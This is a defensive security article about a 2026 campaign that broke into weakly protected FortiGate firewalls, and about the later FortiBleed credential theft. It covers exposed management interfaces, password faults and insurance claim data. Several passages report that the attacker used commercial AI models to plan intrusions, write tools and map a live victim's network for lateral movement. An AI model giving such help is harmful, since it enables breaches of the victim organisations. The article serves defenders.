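# Defensive lessons from the AI-assisted FortiGate firewall breaches reported by Amazon in February 2026

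## What Amazon reported and what it told defenders to do

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. FortiGate is a widely used line of security appliances made by Fortinet. The attacker had limited technical skill and relied on commercial generative AI to plan the intrusions and write the tools. Amazon's threat intelligence team discovered the operation, and CJ Moses, chief information security officer of Amazon Integrated Security, described it on 20 February in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post on the security blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm.

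Amazon's team saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the FortiGate software. The firewalls' administrator login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. Most of Amazon's advice therefore covered basic security measures: strong passwords, a second login factor, limited exposure to the internet, patching, a divided internal network and protected backups.

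### Why a firewall is worth breaking into

A firewall sits between an organisation's internal network and the internet, and allows or blocks traffic according to rules that administrators set. A FortiGate often also serves as the organisation's VPN gateway. A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection across the public internet, and remote staff log in to it through the gateway. Once they have logged in, their laptops can reach the office file server much as they would from inside the office.

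Administrators configure the firewall through its management interface, a separate login page or service. Remote staff need to reach the VPN gateway from anywhere, but they don't need the management interface. If that interface is reachable from the public internet, anyone can try passwords on it, and anyone who guesses an administrator's password controls the firewall.

Behind the firewall, many organisations keep their user accounts in Active Directory, a Microsoft system. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services Overview*, it stores information about each account, including names and passwords, and makes that information available to authorised users on the network. TechTarget's *What is Active Directory (AD)?* explains that administrators also use it to manage permissions. The servers that run it are called domain controllers. An intruder who gains a Domain Administrator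 account can in effect act as anyone in the organisation.

An intruder can often get from the firewall to Active Directory with a single file, the FortiGate's configuration file. According to AWS, it contains the usernames and passwords of VPN users and administrators, a full map of the internal network, the firewall rules, and the settings for VPN links to other sites. Someone who holds the file can recover the VPN users' original passwords from their stored form, which should not be possible with the one-way hashes that many systems store instead. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026) also lists the accounts that the firewall uses to log in to a directory and look up users. With this information, an intruder can log in through the VPN, find other systems on the network, and sometimes log in to the directory that controls them.

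### How the intrusions went

The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate management interfaces and tried commonly reused credentials on those that responded. Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns* (2026) called this a brute-force attack, which usually means making a very large number of guesses. AWS's description is closer to password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts or devices. A lockout that triggers only after many wrong guesses may therefore not stop the attacker.

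When a login worked, the attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration file and used scripts written with AI help to decrypt and sort it. The attacker then connected through the victim's VPN with the stolen credentials and ran a custom tool that mapped the internal network and identified the domain controllers. In the confirmed compromises, the attacker copied the complete credential database from Active Directory. In at least one of them, the attacker had the Domain Administrator's password in plain text, either because the same password was used on the firewall or because it was weak.

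The attacker then targeted backup servers, particularly those running Veeam software. These servers tend to hold powerful credentials because they have to read everything they copy. Victims of ransomware (software that locks up an organisation's data until it pays) would also restore their data from them, and AWS treated the attacker's interest in them as possible preparation for ransomware. It reported no case in which the attacker deployed any. In *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*, Cimpanu (2026) found that commentators generally believed the attacker was an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the access to others. Cimpanu thought this was a fair reading of the available evidence. If it is right, the worst damage to some victims might come later and from somebody else.

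CyberInsider gives more detail on one intrusion, in which the attacker entered the firewall of an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region through a read-only support account and took the full configuration. The account's read-only status gave no protection because the attacker only needed to read the configuration. Two scripts then probably decrypted the stored passwords using CVE-2019-6693, a flaw catalogued in 2019 in how Fortinet devices encrypted them, and the results included valid Active Directory credentials. Amazon's finding that the attacker exploited no FortiGate vulnerability therefore seems right about the initial entry, but this older flaw may well have helped the attacker afterward.

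The attacker used AI from at least two commercial providers. AWS did not name them, but outside researchers, whose work Cimpanu summarised, identified the models as Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The attacker relied mainly on one service to plan attacks and write tools, and turned to the other for help moving around inside a particular network. Once, the attacker submitted a live victim's entire internal network layout, with confirmed credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach further systems. Moses judged that an operation of this scale would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team, though the attacker usually gave up on well-defended networks and looked for easier ones.

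### How Amazon knew

During routine work, Amazon's team identified a server that hosted malicious tools. On the same publicly accessible infrastructure, the attacker had carelessly left AI-written attack plans, victims' configurations and the source code of its own software, all unencrypted. An independent researcher who writes the blog Cyber and Ramen also analysed an open server, which held 1,402 files in 139 directories according to Computing. The internet address Computing gives for it is one of two that AWS attributed to the attacker, so the two investigations almost certainly concern the same campaign.

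This evidence is unusually good because it shows what the attacker planned and how the attempts turned out, whereas investigators normally have to reconstruct a break-in from traces on the victim's systems. The evidence on totals is less complete. Amazon's dates mark the period in which its team saw activity. Cimpanu reports that the Cyber and Ramen analysis put the start in December 2025, when the attacker was still experimenting. Williams (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, adds that the attacker was then using a publicly available tool to connect AI models to hacking software and replaced it with a custom system within eight weeks.

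The number of victims is also uncertain. Logs on the server show that one run of the attacker's software worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries. CyberInsider reports that the work on each target started from a FortiGate configuration, which would suggest that the attacker held far more than 600 configurations, but Williams and Computing call the 2,516 only potential targets. The 600 devices may also belong to fewer than 600 organisations, because AWS saw clusters of neighbouring addresses that pointed to large organisations or to managed service providers, which run IT systems for many clients. Amazon says that "multiple" organisations lost control of Active Directory. CSO Online's *Russian group uses AI to exploit weakly-protected Fortinet firewalls, says Amazon* (2026) puts the number at "hundreds", which Amazon's account does not support.

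### The advice

AWS sorted its recommendations into four groups. The first two deal mainly with how the attacker got in and used one password to obtain others. The other two assume an attacker is already inside the network.

| Group | Weakness it answers | What Amazon advised |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate appliance audit | Management interfaces open to the internet, common passwords, single-factor login | Take management interfaces off the internet, or admit only known addresses and use a bastion host or separate management network. Change default and common credentials. Replace all SSL-VPN user credentials. Require multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrators and VPN users. Look for unauthorised administrator accounts and rule changes. Check VPN logs for unexpected locations. |
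| Credential hygiene | One stolen password that opens several systems | Find passwords shared between VPN and Active Directory accounts. Require MFA for all VPN access. Enforce unique, complex passwords, above all for Domain Administrators. Review and replace service account credentials, especially those for backups. |
| Detection after entry | Intruders who pass for legitimate users | Watch for unexpected copying of Active Directory data, new scheduled tasks and accounts with innocent-looking names, remote management from VPN addresses, forged answers to name lookups on the local network, and unauthorised access to stored backup credentials. |
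| Backup hardening | Backups that an intruder can raid for passwords or destroy | Isolate backup servers from the general network. Patch backup software. Monitor backup servers for unauthorised PowerShell modules. Keep immutable copies. |

A bastion host is a single, closely guarded machine that administrators must go through to reach anything else. SSL-VPN, the type of VPN that remote staff use on these firewalls, relies on the same encryption as secure websites. MFA requires a second proof of identity at login besides the password, such as a security key or a one-time code. Service accounts belong to programs rather than people, so administrators often forget about them. PowerShell is a Windows scripting tool that both administrators and intruders use. An immutable copy is a backup that nobody can alter or delete, even with administrator rights.

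The item about copying Active Directory data refers to an attack in which an intruder's computer poses as a domain controller and asks a real one for its password hashes. Domain controllers exchange this kind of data with each other, so a request should raise an alarm when it comes from a machine with no legitimate reason to make one.

Amazon told defenders to give priority to unusual behaviour, such as strange patterns of VPN login or someone moving from the VPN to one internal machine after another. The usual shortcut is to search logs for indicators of compromise, which are known traces of a particular attacker, such as internet addresses or files. Amazon published the attacker's two addresses but warned that such searches would be of limited use here, because the attacker relied heavily on open-source tools that professional security testers also run, which means a match may be innocent.

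AWS also recommended that its cloud customers use four of its own services, GuardDuty, Inspector, Security Hub and Systems Manager Patch Manager, to detect threats, scan for weaknesses and keep software up to date. Amazon has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells these products, but an organisation can follow everything in the table without buying any of them. The early coverage did not include Fortinet's view. CRN asked the company for comment but had received no reply when it published *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* (2026).

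### Amazon's larger claim

Moses also expected AI-assisted attacks to keep growing in volume, from skilled and unskilled attackers alike, and wrote in AWS's post that "strong defensive fundamentals remain the most effective countermeasure". He named four: patching devices at the network's edge, credential hygiene, network segmentation (dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest) and detecting intruders after they get in.

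The campaign is much better evidence for some of the fundamentals on this list than for others, though that doesn't make the advice bad. The list puts patching edge devices first, but the attacker got past these firewalls without needing an unpatched flaw, and the FortiGate part of Amazon's checklist doesn't mention patches. Exposed management interfaces made the campaign possible and come first in the checklist, but they are missing from the list of fundamentals. The checklist covers segmentation mostly as the isolation of backup servers.

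"Most effective" also implies a comparison, and Moses did not make one. He said on LinkedIn, as CSO Online reported, that organisations with strong credential hygiene, MFA and proper segmentation had blocked these attacks. He gave no count of these organisations, but this is plausible and agrees with the attacker's own notes. His claim also concerns a weak attacker who had plenty of easier targets. The FortiBleed credential-harvesting campaign is a harder case. *Dismantling FortiBleed* (SOCRadar, 2026) traced it back to at least February 2026. *FortiBleed hit 86,000 firewalls by exploiting something nobody can patch away* (Paganini, 2026) reported that it had compromised 86,644 Fortinet firewalls by October.

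The first outside analysts mostly agreed with Amazon. Jeff Pollard of the research firm Forrester told CSO Online that, unlike many recent attacks on Fortinet equipment, this one resulted from how customers had configured the devices, and that if anything it "makes those basics more important". He was more struck by the evidence that AI had let the attacker reach so far. Fernando Montenegro, who leads the cybersecurity practice at the analyst firm Futurum, said that putting the basics in place may not be simple, because security teams have limited budgets and many competing priorities that outsiders do not see. He also thought that attackers' use of AI was quickly raising the standard for acceptable practice. If so, Moses's "remain" slightly understates the change, because organisations now need to quickly find and remove weak passwords on exposed login pages that they might once have got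 away with for years.

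## Taking management interfaces off the public internet

Amazon's first instruction to FortiGate owners was to make sure their management interfaces are not exposed to the internet. A service is exposed if anyone on the public internet can open a connection to it, even if a strong password stops them from logging in. An organisation's attack surface is everything it exposes. Each exposed service gives outsiders a place to try passwords and a program that may have flaws they can exploit.

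### What has to stay reachable

A firewall can forward internet traffic without showing strangers its VPN or management login page. People use "exposed" loosely about firewalls because every firewall that guards an internet connection is in some sense on the internet. When an employee in the office opens a news site, the traffic passes through the firewall, and nobody logs in to it. When an employee at home connects to the VPN, the firewall is the destination, and its VPN gateway handles the connection. When an administrator opens the management interface, the firewall is again the destination, but a different service handles the connection.

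FortiGates apply ordinary firewall policies to traffic that passes through the device and "local-in policies" to traffic addressed to the device itself. An administrator can therefore write strict rules for the office network and still leave the management login open to the public internet.

The VPN gateway usually has to stay open because staff connect from homes and hotels whose IP addresses nobody knows in advance. In the campaign that Amazon described, closing the management interface to the internet would have removed the page where the attacker tried passwords, and so the easy route to the configuration file. The attacker could still have tried the VPN login. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Credential Compromise of FortiGate Devices ("FortiBleed")* (2026), the criminals behind FortiBleed guessed passwords and tried stolen ones against both internet-facing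 FortiGate and VPN portals.

A VPN user's password is less useful to an attacker than an administrator's because it gives no control of the firewall, but it still lets the attacker into the internal network with that user's access. Gateway software also has flaws. ThaiCERT's *Over 10,000 Fortinet Firewalls Worldwide Still Vulnerable to 2FA Bypass Attacks* (2026) reports that Shadowserver, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, found more than 10,000 exposed Fortinet firewalls without the patch for CVE-2020-12812. This flaw, disclosed in 2020, lets attackers bypass the second login factor on the VPN. Closing the management interface does not fix it, so the gateway needs its own protection, mainly MFA and prompt patching.

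### Four ways to close the management interface

The simplest remedy is to switch off administration on the port that faces the internet, so that administrators can connect only through the device's internal ports. Fortinet's *FortiCloud SSO*, a page of the company's administration guide, recommends this as the normal arrangement. It prevents anyone outside the network from guessing passwords on the management interface. People inside the network may still be able to reach the interface, including an intruder who has logged in through the VPN with a stolen password. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, therefore told FortiBleed victims to take firewall administration off the public internet and restrict it to trusted internal networks.

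Organisations that need to administer the firewall from outside can keep the interface on the internet-facing port but allow connections only from known addresses, such as the head office's. FortiGates offer two ways to do this, which work differently.

The "trusted hosts" setting limits the addresses from which an individual administrator account can log in. Fortinet's *Technical Tip* on best practices for administrators explains that the firewall drops a login from any other address, even if the password is correct, and that each account can list at most ten addresses or address ranges. However, Fortinet's *Technical Tip* on brute-force attacks warns that if even one administrator account has no trusted hosts, the firewall still accepts management connections from anywhere. A local-in policy avoids this problem because it applies to the port, regardless of which accounts exist.

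Either method protects only as well as its list of permitted addresses. An attacker who controls a computer at a permitted address gets through, and a list that includes a whole internet provider's range admits many strangers. Listing permitted addresses is still far better than listing banned ones. In the attacks on Fortinet's single sign-on feature described below, the intruders logged in from several addresses and then appear to have moved to others belonging to Cloudflare, a large internet services company. A list permitting only the head office would have blocked all of these addresses without the owner having to discover each one first.

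A bastion host takes this further, because the firewall accepts management connections only from that one guarded machine. The organisation can then require a second factor, record what administrators do and cut off access in one place. However, a compromise of the bastion would be very serious. If it had a weak password and anyone on the internet could reach it, an attacker could break into it in the same way as an exposed firewall, then use it to reach the firewall's management interface.

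An out-of-band management network keeps administration separate from ordinary office traffic. The firewall connects to it through a port used only for management. An intruder who comes in through the VPN or an infected laptop can't reach the management page from there, and administrators can still reach the firewall when the main network is down. This setup requires extra equipment and upkeep. Administrators who work remotely also need a way into the management network, perhaps a separate VPN or a mobile data connection, which adds to the attack surface.

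### Why an unusual port number is no defence

Services on a device use numbered ports, normally 443 for a secure web page. Administrators often move the management page to another port in the hope that attackers won't find it. Fortinet still includes this in a list of tips, with 10500 as an example, alongside better measures such as long passwords and local-in policies.

Moving a management page to an unusual port reduces the noise from scans that check only common ports, but it leaves the page as exposed as before. The attacker's tools in Amazon's case scanned ports 443, 8443, 10443 and 4443, so a page on port 10500 would apparently have escaped that scan. But a program can work through all of the roughly 65,000 port numbers, and adding another one to a scan takes the attacker almost no effort. Some of the clusters that AWS linked to large organisations or managed service providers shared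 the same non-standard management port, so some of the victims had probably moved their login pages and were breached anyway. A port number shared across many clients may even help an attacker work out which firewalls belong together.

### When a good password made no difference

Strong, unique passwords and MFA would probably have stopped the attacker in Amazon's report, even on an exposed management interface. The best reason to close the interface as well is that attackers exploited three flaws in Fortinet's single sign-on feature in the weeks around the start of Amazon's case.

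Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person log in once to a central service, which then confirms their identity to other systems. With FortiCloud SSO, an administrator logs in to Fortinet's cloud service, and the firewall grants access based on a message from that service. The message uses a standard format called SAML and is cryptographically signed to prove its origin. In its notice of 9 December 2025 on CVE-2025-59718 and CVE-2025-59719, Fortinet (2025) disclosed that some of its products did not check the signature properly. An attacker could send a forged message and gain administrator access without a password.

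The feature is off by default, but it turns on when an administrator registers the device through its web page, unless the administrator notices a switch and disables it. The *January 29 Advisory* (2026) from Censys, a company that catalogues internet-connected systems, describes this as a common way the feature gets turned on. Many owners may not have known it was on.

The December patch did not stop attackers from getting into fully patched firewalls in January, as Fortinet confirmed (Field Effect, *Fortinet Confirms New SAML SSO Issue Under Active Exploitation*, 2026). They used another flaw, CVE-2026-24858. According to Fortinet's *Administrative FortiCloud SSO authentication bypass*, it let someone with a FortiCloud account and one registered device log in to devices registered to other customers. The attackers did this from two malicious accounts. They downloaded the configuration file,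 as the attacker in Amazon's report did, and added administrator accounts so that they could return.

Fortinet locked the two accounts on 22 January, switched FortiCloud SSO off for everyone on 26 January and restored it the next day for devices with fixed software. Until then, owners of fully updated devices had no further patch to install, but they could turn the SSO feature off or make the management interface unreachable.

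The official notices are not very clear on whether making the management interface unreachable from the internet would have worked. Fortinet's December notice gives one workaround, turning off FortiCloud login. Its 27 January notice tells customers to upgrade and doesn't mention restricting access. CISA's 28 January alert, reposted on a security forum (TripleHelix, 2026, *Alert Fortinet Releases Guidance to Address Ongoing Exploitation of Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*), urges users to check "internet-accessible" products for signs of compromise and install updates, but doesn't tell them to close the interface.

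On 22 January, while the cause was still unclear, Fortinet advised customers to restrict administrative access from the internet. Puglia (2026), in *Fortinet SSO Bypass*, quotes the company's warning that the problem might affect every form of SAML single sign-on, and adds that customers must follow this advice. Fortinet later narrowed the warning. CVE-2026-24858 did not affect customers who used a different login provider. The Austrian response team CERT.at (2025) had already recommended in December that owners limit management interfaces to trusted internal networks.

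However the attacker obtains the false proof of identity, they still have to present it to the firewall's management page, which they can't do if the firewall drops the connection first. Criminal IP, a security company, describes attackers who began by scanning for reachable Fortinet management pages.

An SSO administrator account can't have trusted hosts. A Fortinet support article explains that if every local administrator account has them, a visitor from any other address gets no login prompt, and so can't use SSO either. If even one local account lacks trusted hosts, this protection is lost. Fortinet's guide to the feature therefore recommends a local-in policy for owners who must use a public interface.

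Properly restricting the interface would therefore very likely have stopped all three attacks from the open internet, although neither Fortinet's vulnerability notices nor CISA's alert says so outright. It would not have stopped someone already inside the network, which is one reason owners still had to patch. The benefits of closing the interface also outlasted the attacks. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* reports that Fortinet believes FortiBleed partly reused credentials from these earlier break-ins.

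### How many devices are exposed

No published figure shows exactly how many FortiGate management interfaces can be reached from the public internet. The closest is a Shadowserver count from December 2025, reported in IBTimes UK's *FortiCloud SSO Exposure*, of more than 25,000 Fortinet devices on the internet with FortiCloud SSO switched on. The count leaves out devices with SSO switched off, so the total number of exposed Fortinet management pages was presumably higher. The National CIO Review's *Nearly 11,000 Fortinet Firewalls at Risk as SSO Exploit Escalates* gives a lower figure from a later date. The drop may be good news about SSO, but it isn't evidence that 14,000 owners closed their management interfaces, because turning off SSO would also remove a device from the count.

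Counts connected with FortiBleed are larger and mix the two kinds of login. CISA's June 2026 bulletin reported leaked credentials for about 74,000 devices and linked to a news article whose headline called this half of all internet-facing devices. That would make roughly 150,000 reachable devices, though a headline is weak evidence, and many of those devices may have exposed only their VPN gateways.

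Fortinet's customers are not the only ones with exposed logins. *Cyber Threat Index 2025* (2025), from the cyber-insurer Coalition, reports that more than 65% of businesses had at least one web login panel open to the internet when they applied to Coalition for cover.

### What insurance claims add

Insurers can compare how often customers with and without an exposed login file claims. The latest figures from Coalition, a cyber insurer, appear in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), and older ones in a TechTarget article. At-Bay, another insurer, published its own comparison in *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025).

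| Reported by | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Coalition's claims for 2025, from more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries | VPN login panel exposed to the internet, or not | 3 to 4 times more likely to have a cyber incident |
| Help Net Security | The same | Remote desktop software exposed, or not | 3 to 8 times more likely to report a claim |
| At-Bay | More than 100,000 policy years, from 2021 to early 2025 | VPN run on the firm's own equipment, against a cloud-based VPN or none | Nearly 4 times more likely to suffer ransomware |
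| TechTarget | Coalition's policyholders, 2021 to 2023 | Fortinet device exposed to the internet, or not | Twice as likely to submit a claim |

In At-Bay's breakdown by product, the figure for Fortinet VPNs was 5.3 times, according to TechRadar's *Even the most complex and advanced business VPN tools*.

The insurers' samples are large and their results agree in direction. But most of the comparisons concern the VPN gateway, which has to stay open, and none isolates an exposed firewall management interface. The closest parallel is probably remote desktop software, which lets someone operate a computer from a distance, and it has the worst upper figure in the table. The data support the general idea that exposed logins are risky, but they don't show how much an owner would reduce risk by taking the management interface off the public internet.

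They may also overstate the effect of exposure, most obviously because of firm size. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), the index of ransomware claims for 2025 is 68 for firms with revenue under $25 million, 199 for those between $25 million and $100 million, and 304 for larger ones. Bigger firms are also more likely to run their own VPN equipment. As an invented example, if 60% of the firms with such equipment were in the middle band and the rest in the lowest, compared with 10% and 90% of the firms without it, the firms with their own VPN would file about 1.8 times as many ransomware claims even if the equipment made no difference to risk. TechRadar notes that At-Bay adjusted for how common each product is, but that would not remove the effect of size.

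Carelessness could inflate the ratios too. A firm that leaves a login page open for years may also have old software and weak passwords, and the insurer's comparison attributes all the resulting claims to the open page. A firm with no VPN may have fewer computers worth attacking.

A single criminal group can also shift the numbers considerably. Of At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims with a known entry point, 73% began at a VPN, up from 38% in 2023. But one group, Akira, accounted for more than 40% of all 2025 ransomware claims, and 86% of its attacks hit firms that had equipment from another manufacturer, SonicWall. Fortinet devices were the entry point in 17% of the ransomware cases that began with remote access.

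The effect of measurement error is harder to judge. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) notes that internet scans often fail to match addresses to their owners and cover small and medium-sized organisations poorly. Random errors would blur the difference between exposed and unexposed firms and make the ratios too low. If scans find the exposed logins of large firms more reliably, they make the problem of firm size worse. At-Bay also sells security monitoring, so it benefits when customers worry about their VPNs.

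Exposure appears to raise risk, though probably by less than the headline ratios suggest. The case for closing the management interface to the public internet holds whatever the exact figure, because the attackers in Amazon's case and in the SSO attacks entered through that interface, and few people have a legitimate need to reach it from an arbitrary address.

### The small firm with an outside contractor

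Many small firms employ nobody who can configure a firewall, so they pay a managed service provider to do it remotely. If the provider's technicians work from home on IP addresses that keep changing, leaving the management page open to everyone looks like the only practical choice. These firms can't assume that attackers will overlook them because they are small. At-Bay found that ransomware claims from its smallest customers, those with revenue under $25 million, became 21% more frequent in 2025.

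The usual solution is to route the technicians' connections through one fixed address. They log in to the contractor's own bastion host or VPN with a second factor, then connect from there to the client's firewall. A local-in policy on that firewall accepts management connections only from that address. The small firm needs no new equipment, and the technicians can still work from anywhere.

This arrangement moves much of the risk to the contractor. Anyone who breaks into the contractor's bastion can reach the management pages of all its clients, and there are signs that the victims in Amazon's report included managed service providers, which suggests the danger is real. The firewall should therefore still require its own strong credentials and a second factor for connections from the permitted address, and each client should have different administrator passwords. A firm choosing a contractor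 could reasonably ask how its technicians reach their clients' firewalls, and treat direct access from any location as a bad sign.

Alternatively, the contractor can log in through the client's VPN and administer the firewall from inside the network, which exposes nothing new to the internet. However, a technician who breaks the VPN settings by mistake also loses remote access, so somebody on site must be able to plug a laptop into an internal port and follow instructions over the phone. The firm should restrict the management page to the contractor's VPN account, or every remote employee will be able to open it.

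Making access more convenient can undo these restrictions. Fortinet's support article on trusted hosts describes a client whose contractor has limited every local administrator account to the contractor's own network. The client then asks for single sign-on so that its staff can view the settings from the office, but the staff never see a login page. Fortinet suggests adding a dummy account with no permissions, whose trusted hosts cover the office network. This lets the staff reach the login page while keeping it hidden from outsiders. Removing the address limit from one of the existing accounts would instead open the page to the entire internet.

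The owner of a small firm can make a rough check without understanding any of these settings. The owner turns off Wi-Fi on a phone, so that it uses the mobile network, and opens the exact address the contractor uses to manage the firewall. If a login page appears, strangers can probably see it too.

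## Eliminating default, weak and reused passwords

Passwords matter even after the management interface is closed, because strangers can still try to guess them at the VPN login. Amazon's password advice addresses several different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Four faults and the attacks that exploit them

A default password is one that a manufacturer or installer set and nobody changed, so anyone with the manual may know it. A guessable password is one the owner chose but many other people would also choose, such as the company's name followed by the year. A reused password opens more than one service, such as a VPN account and an online shop. A leaked password is one an attacker already has, for instance because malware copied it from someone's browser. One password can have several of these faults.

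In dictionary guessing, attackers try a long list of likely passwords on a single account. In password spraying, as in the case Amazon reported, they spread a few guesses over many targets. In credential stuffing, they try username and password pairs stolen from one service on another. They can also try a leaked password on the device it came from, which works if the owner never changed it. Reports on FortiBleed often call this credential stuffing too. Using a separate password for every service stops credential stuffing in the strict sense, but it doesn't help if the password leaked from the firewall itself.

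| Fault | Attack | Remedy | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Trying the known factory or installer login on every device of that type | Change it before the device goes online | Installing updates and leaving the password alone |
| Guessable | Dictionary guessing, password spraying | A long, randomly generated password | Adding a digit or symbol to a common word |
| Reused | Credential stuffing | A different password for each service, kept in a password manager | A stronger password used in both places |
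| Leaked | Logging in with it | Replace it everywhere it works | Length or complexity |

The FortiBleed attackers used several of these methods. SOCRadar found that they kept one general list of username and password pairs, probably built from old leaks and purchases, and 16 lists of guesses for FortiGate administrator accounts. They also tried to log in to Synology storage devices, where most of their successful logins used default credentials.

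Making many login attempts achieved little by itself. SpyCloud (2026), a company that tracks stolen credentials, found that the same attackers made about 2.1 billion attempts on 163,650 Microsoft database servers, or roughly 13,000 per server, and got two working logins. One credential-stuffing run against FortiGate VPN portals produced 7,187 working logins, according to SOCRadar. The comparison is rough because owners may look after database servers differently. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* (2026) offers a likely reason for the gap: the attackers had credentials leaked from FortiGates in earlier incidents.

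Hudson Rock's *FortiBleed* reports many extremely complex passwords in the attackers' data, and points out that a 20-character password is as vulnerable as a simple one if the attacker has it in plain text. Hudson Rock sells monitoring for stolen credentials, so it has a reason to stress this, but it is right. The data doesn't show that strong passwords are useless, because the attackers' database recorded successful logins and so leaves out the strong passwords that kept them out.

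### Why a rare fault is still dangerous

Attackers with automated tools don't need to choose between targets, so the owner of a firewall with a weak password can't count on being overlooked. SOCRadar counted more than 430,000 FortiGates among FortiBleed's targets. As an invented example, if 0.5% of them had the same easily guessed administrator password, an attacker who tried it by hand on 100 firewalls would probably get into none, but one who used automated tools to try it on all 430,000 would get into 2,150. There are fewer victims when few firewalls have the password, but that doesn't protect the owners of those that do.

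SOCRadar's *What Is FortiBleed?* reports a real case close to these numbers, in which more than 2,500 Fortinet devices shared one login, an account named admin3 with an easily guessed password. The blog HackingPassion puts the figure at 2,645, about 0.6% of the 430,000.

SOCRadar calls this a default credential. However, HackingPassion notes that FortiGates don't ship with an admin3 account, and suspects that an installer's template or setup script created it on all these devices. A worse possibility is that attackers added it. In *An update on FortiBleed*, Beaumont (2026) wrote that certain passwords recur across victims because a ransomware group had broken into the devices earlier and added its own administrator accounts, with the same passwords each time. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, was helping affected organisations and had seen their logs, but he didn't mention admin3 in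 particular, so either explanation could be right.

A password policy might miss an administrator account that nobody in the organisation uses or knows about. The firewall's owner needs to list every administrator account, find out who uses each one, and delete any that nobody can explain.

### What the account names show

SOCRadar found that 35% of the credentials the FortiBleed attackers had obtained were for generic administrator accounts, 28.3% were for built-in Fortinet system accounts, and 36.7% were for accounts specific to the organisation (The Hacker News, 2026). It concluded that most victims had never renamed default accounts or changed factory passwords.

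The figures don't support the claim about factory passwords, because they describe usernames. An account called "admin" counts as a generic administrator account whether its password was set at the factory, was a bad one the owner chose, or was thirty random characters that leaked in an earlier break-in. A predictable username makes an attacker's work easier, but this breakdown doesn't show how many of the passwords were factory-set.

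The sample has problems too. The counts and percentages in SOCRadar's list of common usernames imply about 30,800 entries, far fewer than the 86,644 compromised devices. The attackers also built their guessing lists around typical FortiGate administrator names, so those names were bound to be common among the successful guesses.

Some of the "built-in" accounts may not be Fortinet's. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told owners to watch for unrecognised accounts with names such as "forticloud" and "fortinet-support". An intruder who wants to keep access has good reason to pick such a name, because an administrator may assume the account belongs to the manufacturer. If Beaumont is right about the dormant accounts, part of the 28.3% reflects earlier break-ins rather than careless setup.

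An attacker is unlikely to guess a username that only one company uses, so many of the credentials for organisation-specific accounts were presumably stolen earlier, as SOCRadar also suspects. Cheek (2026), in *Inside the FortiBleed Dataset*, found other signs of theft in the data, which included 1,358 hosts with internal network addresses and 312 entries named after private Active Directory domains. Outsiders can't see either from the internet, so Cheek concluded that the attackers had read them from firewalls' configurations. If an owner's password leaked this way, replacing it would have helped much more than requiring stronger passwords.

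Renaming the administrator account is still worth a few minutes, because the attacker then has to guess the username as well as the password. But the gain is small, since more than a third of the credentials in SOCRadar's breakdown belonged to accounts with custom names.

### One password for the firewall and the network

Password reuse does the most damage when the same password works on the firewall and in Active Directory. The attacker in Amazon's report may have obtained a Domain Administrator's password this way, though Amazon thought the password might simply have been weak.

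Suppose an attacker has recovered one employee's VPN password from a stolen configuration file. If the employee uses that password only for the VPN, the attacker can connect to the internal network but still has to find a way into an account there. If the employee also uses it for Active Directory, the attacker can immediately log in as that employee, with the same access. If the employee is a domain administrator, the attacker then controls every account in the organisation without guessing or cracking anything on the internal network. Such logins are also hard to spot because the username and password are correct.

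People reuse a password they already know for the VPN out of habit. Many organisations also share passwords deliberately, by connecting the firewall to Active Directory so that staff can use their ordinary account for the VPN. They can then shut a departing employee out of everything by disabling one account. But a password stolen at the VPN also gives access to the internal network, which makes a second factor at the VPN login much more important.

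The account the firewall uses to look up users in the directory is at risk too. The Hacker News reports that Carl Windsor, Fortinet's chief information security officer, told FortiBleed victims whose firewalls connect to a directory to treat this account as compromised. An organisation that used a Domain Administrator account for these lookups has stored its most powerful password on an internet-facing device.

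For VPN accounts that exist only on the firewall, replacing every password with a randomly generated one may be simpler than doing the audit Amazon recommends. The new passwords won't match any in Active Directory unless users later copy them there. As a further precaution, domain administrators can use a separate everyday account for the VPN and never enter the Domain Administrator password on the firewall.

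Beaumont estimated that the FortiBleed attackers had stolen firewall credentials from tens of thousands of organisations and had definitely compromised the internal networks of about a thousand. Nobody has published how many of the thousand had reused a password. Reused passwords are only one way to get from a firewall into the internal network, but they are among the easiest for an attacker to try.

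### How long, how complex and how often to change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) probably publishes the most influential guidance on passwords. NIST writes it for federal agencies, but many other organisations follow it. The current version is revision 4 of Special Publication 800-63B, which Enzoic's *Enforcing NIST Password Security Compliance* dates to August 2025.

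NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of that publication, sets a minimum of 15 characters where the password is the only proof of identity, and eight where the login also needs a second factor. Systems must check each new password against a blocklist of common, expected and compromised ones, and reject any match. They must let people use password managers and must not demand a mixture of character types. They must not make people change passwords at regular intervals, but must force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

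The bans on requiring mixed character types and routine password changes surprise many people, because workplaces imposed both requirements for years. But people respond to such rules predictably. Many will choose something like "Password1!" when asked for a capital, a digit and a symbol, and will change "Summer2026!" to "Autumn2026!" when told to update it after three months. Attackers exploit this predictability. According to SOCRadar, the FortiBleed attackers' password-cracking software built guesses by combining usernames and domain names from the stolen data with typical corporate password rules.

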